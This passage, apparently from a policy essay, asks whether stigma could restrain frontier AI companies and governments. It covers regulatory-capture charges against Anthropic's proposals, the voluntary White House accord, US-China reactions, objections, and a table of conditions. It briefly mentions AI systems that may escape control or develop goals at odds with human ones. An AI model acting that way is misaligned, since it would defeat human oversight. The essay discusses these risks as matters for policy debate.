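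Stigma is easier to see in the election campaigns around these votes. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the sitting Republican, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won, though his victory had many causes. More than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign staff urged their party's leaders to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund with backers in the AI industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. They treated the industry's money as tainted, which is closer to the loss of status that Link and Phelan describe than general unease about AI is.

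### Who has the standing to ask for limits?

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside AI companies, as well as the speed limit. The government could also block training or releases. The essay set off an argument about motives. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the proposal obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs while firms with many small custom models cannot.

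The arithmetic supports Sacks's charge. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. Legislators could exempt small firms by setting a compute threshold, but small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The charge fits the speed limit less well, because a wait before using a new model for AI research would most hinder the leading companies, whose models are good at it.

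Anthropic has also accepted some of the burden itself by waiting 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long as Amodei wants everyone to wait. One would expect this from a company that believes in the rule but fears falling behind competitors if it follows the rule alone.

Supporters of regulation have doubts as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Anthropic wants to help set the pace of a race it is winning. Sacks is open to a similar objection, because he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology firms. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides more than a year ago.

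A rule can be sensible even if its author profits from it, so Amodei's commercial interests don't settle whether his proposals are good. They matter more for stigma, which depends on who condemns the technology. Executives who say their own products may escape control give campaigners valuable testimony, but they may still oppose a ban. Amodei, for example, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

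For now, the companies' main shared commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump described it as "morally binding", so the only penalty for breaking it is disgrace. But critics need a clear breach to condemn, and they will find few because the text is short and deliberately light-touch.

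### Washington and Beijing

Both governments rejected the September call to slow down. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

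China had a reason to treat the proposal as hostile, because Amodei asked Washington in the same essay to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

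Hatz describes a precedent, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A proposal that preserves one country's lead is unlikely to look fair to its rival. The NPT also preserved an advantage, but one that both superpowers shared and wanted to protect.

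Campaigners have more ways to use stigma in a democracy than in an autocracy. Americans can vote against data centers, sue developers and embarrass senators. Chinese citizens can do much less, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Campaigners could therefore slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, a danger that critics also see in the nuclear ban treaty.

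Fear of AI may do more than shame to restrain the Chinese government. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September China's state security minister listed six dangers from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. If the government came to believe this, it would have its own reason to restrain its companies. Evangelista's history of Soviet arms control suggests that scientists who can talk to insiders would do more to convince it than protesters abroad.

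Trump's position has also shifted slightly. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account is short and adds little. If the two governments act on this, they will probably begin with a non-use norm for weapons, because they can accept one without giving up AI development.

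### Objections and replies

More than a billion people use AI, whereas hardly anyone has ever had a personal use for a nuclear weapon. This is a strong objection to stigmatizing AI as a whole, but a weaker one to stigmatizing only systems more capable than today's products, since people could keep using chatbots under a ban on superintelligence. The ballot measures also suggest that people can use a technology and still resist the companies behind it, because many of the voters who rejected data centers presumably use the services that run in them.

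AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima either. The July hacking alarmed Altman, but it produced no victims whose suffering the public could picture. A norm can form without a disaster, as the one against human cloning did, but governments had much less to gain from cloning than they have from AI. Hatz reports research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. A comparable shock might do the same for proposals to limit AI, but relying on one would be unwise, since a disaster could be too mild to change minds or too severe to recover from.

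Stigma could also drive away the employees who care most about safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are especially careful about safety. If shame leads half of the careful ones and a tenth of the others to leave, 820 remain, and 100 of them are careful. The company has lost 18 percent of its researchers, and the careful share has fallen from 20 percent to about 12. Those who leave can testify in public, as Pasechnik did about Soviet germ weapons. But they would probably have more influence by threatening to leave together, because the company could still try to persuade them to stay.

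A stigmatized company may also hide more of its work, which could cancel the effect of a stronger penalty. Hatz also cites a study arguing that secrecy damages the trust needed for cooperation. But companies are not very good at keeping secrets. Mills's two dozen sources discussed models that their employers had not released, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite wartime security. Power stations and chip orders are even harder to hide, so secrecy is a bigger problem for a rule about automated research than for a compute threshold.

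Partisanship may do more lasting damage. Guggenheim (2026) writes in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that a moratorium on data centers was "going mainstream" among House Democrats by July. Trump has likened critics of AI to "very negative forces". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). That improves the chances of a law but could also make restraint a partisan cause. Each new president might then reverse the last one's rules, as has happened with American landmine policy. The Ohio campaign is more hopeful because a bipartisan group supported charter amendments in ten communities and won them all, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

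Finally, norms may form too slowly. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its tipping point. In September a former Anthropic researcher drew wide attention by claiming that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade. Anyone who takes such forecasts seriously cannot wait for a norm to be internalized. The landmine campaign won a treaty in about five years, but the largest military powers did not join it.

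Change can happen faster among frontier developers because there are so few of them. Four companies reversed their public position in nine hours, and 190 governments could not move that quickly. But Macy and Evtushenko found that small groups are also unpredictable, and executives can drop a position as quickly as they adopt it. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law requiring the companies to keep their new position.

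### Which conditions hold?

The conditions below come mainly from the histories of nuclear weapons, poison gas and landmines. "States" here means the United States and China, the two governments whose refusal matters most.

| Condition that favours stigma | Companies | States | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics control something the target needs | Met | Uncertain | Companies need staff, capital and building permits. American leaders need votes, but Chinese leaders do not. |
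| The target cares about its reputation | Met | Uncertain | Companies compete for recruits. Both governments answer criticism but have mostly rejected it. |
| Outsiders can recognise a breach | Uncertain | Uncertain | Large training sites are visible, but automated research is not. |
| Rivals accept the same limit | Uncertain | Unmet | Six companies signed a voluntary accord. The two governments have promised guardrails without stating any. |
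| The critics seem impartial | Uncertain | Unmet | Worried employees are credible, but the best-known proposal came from a leading company and included chip controls on China. |
| Support would survive a change of government | Uncertain | Uncertain | Local campaigns cross party lines, while national politics is becoming more partisan. |
| The harm has victims the public can picture | Unmet | Unmet | The known incidents have not produced a Hiroshima or a Lucky Dragon. |
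| The target can manage without the technology | Unmet | Unmet | Some companies have no other business, and both governments regard AI as a source of national power. |
| There is enough time for a norm to form | Uncertain | Uncertain | Companies can change course quickly, but nobody knows how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive. |
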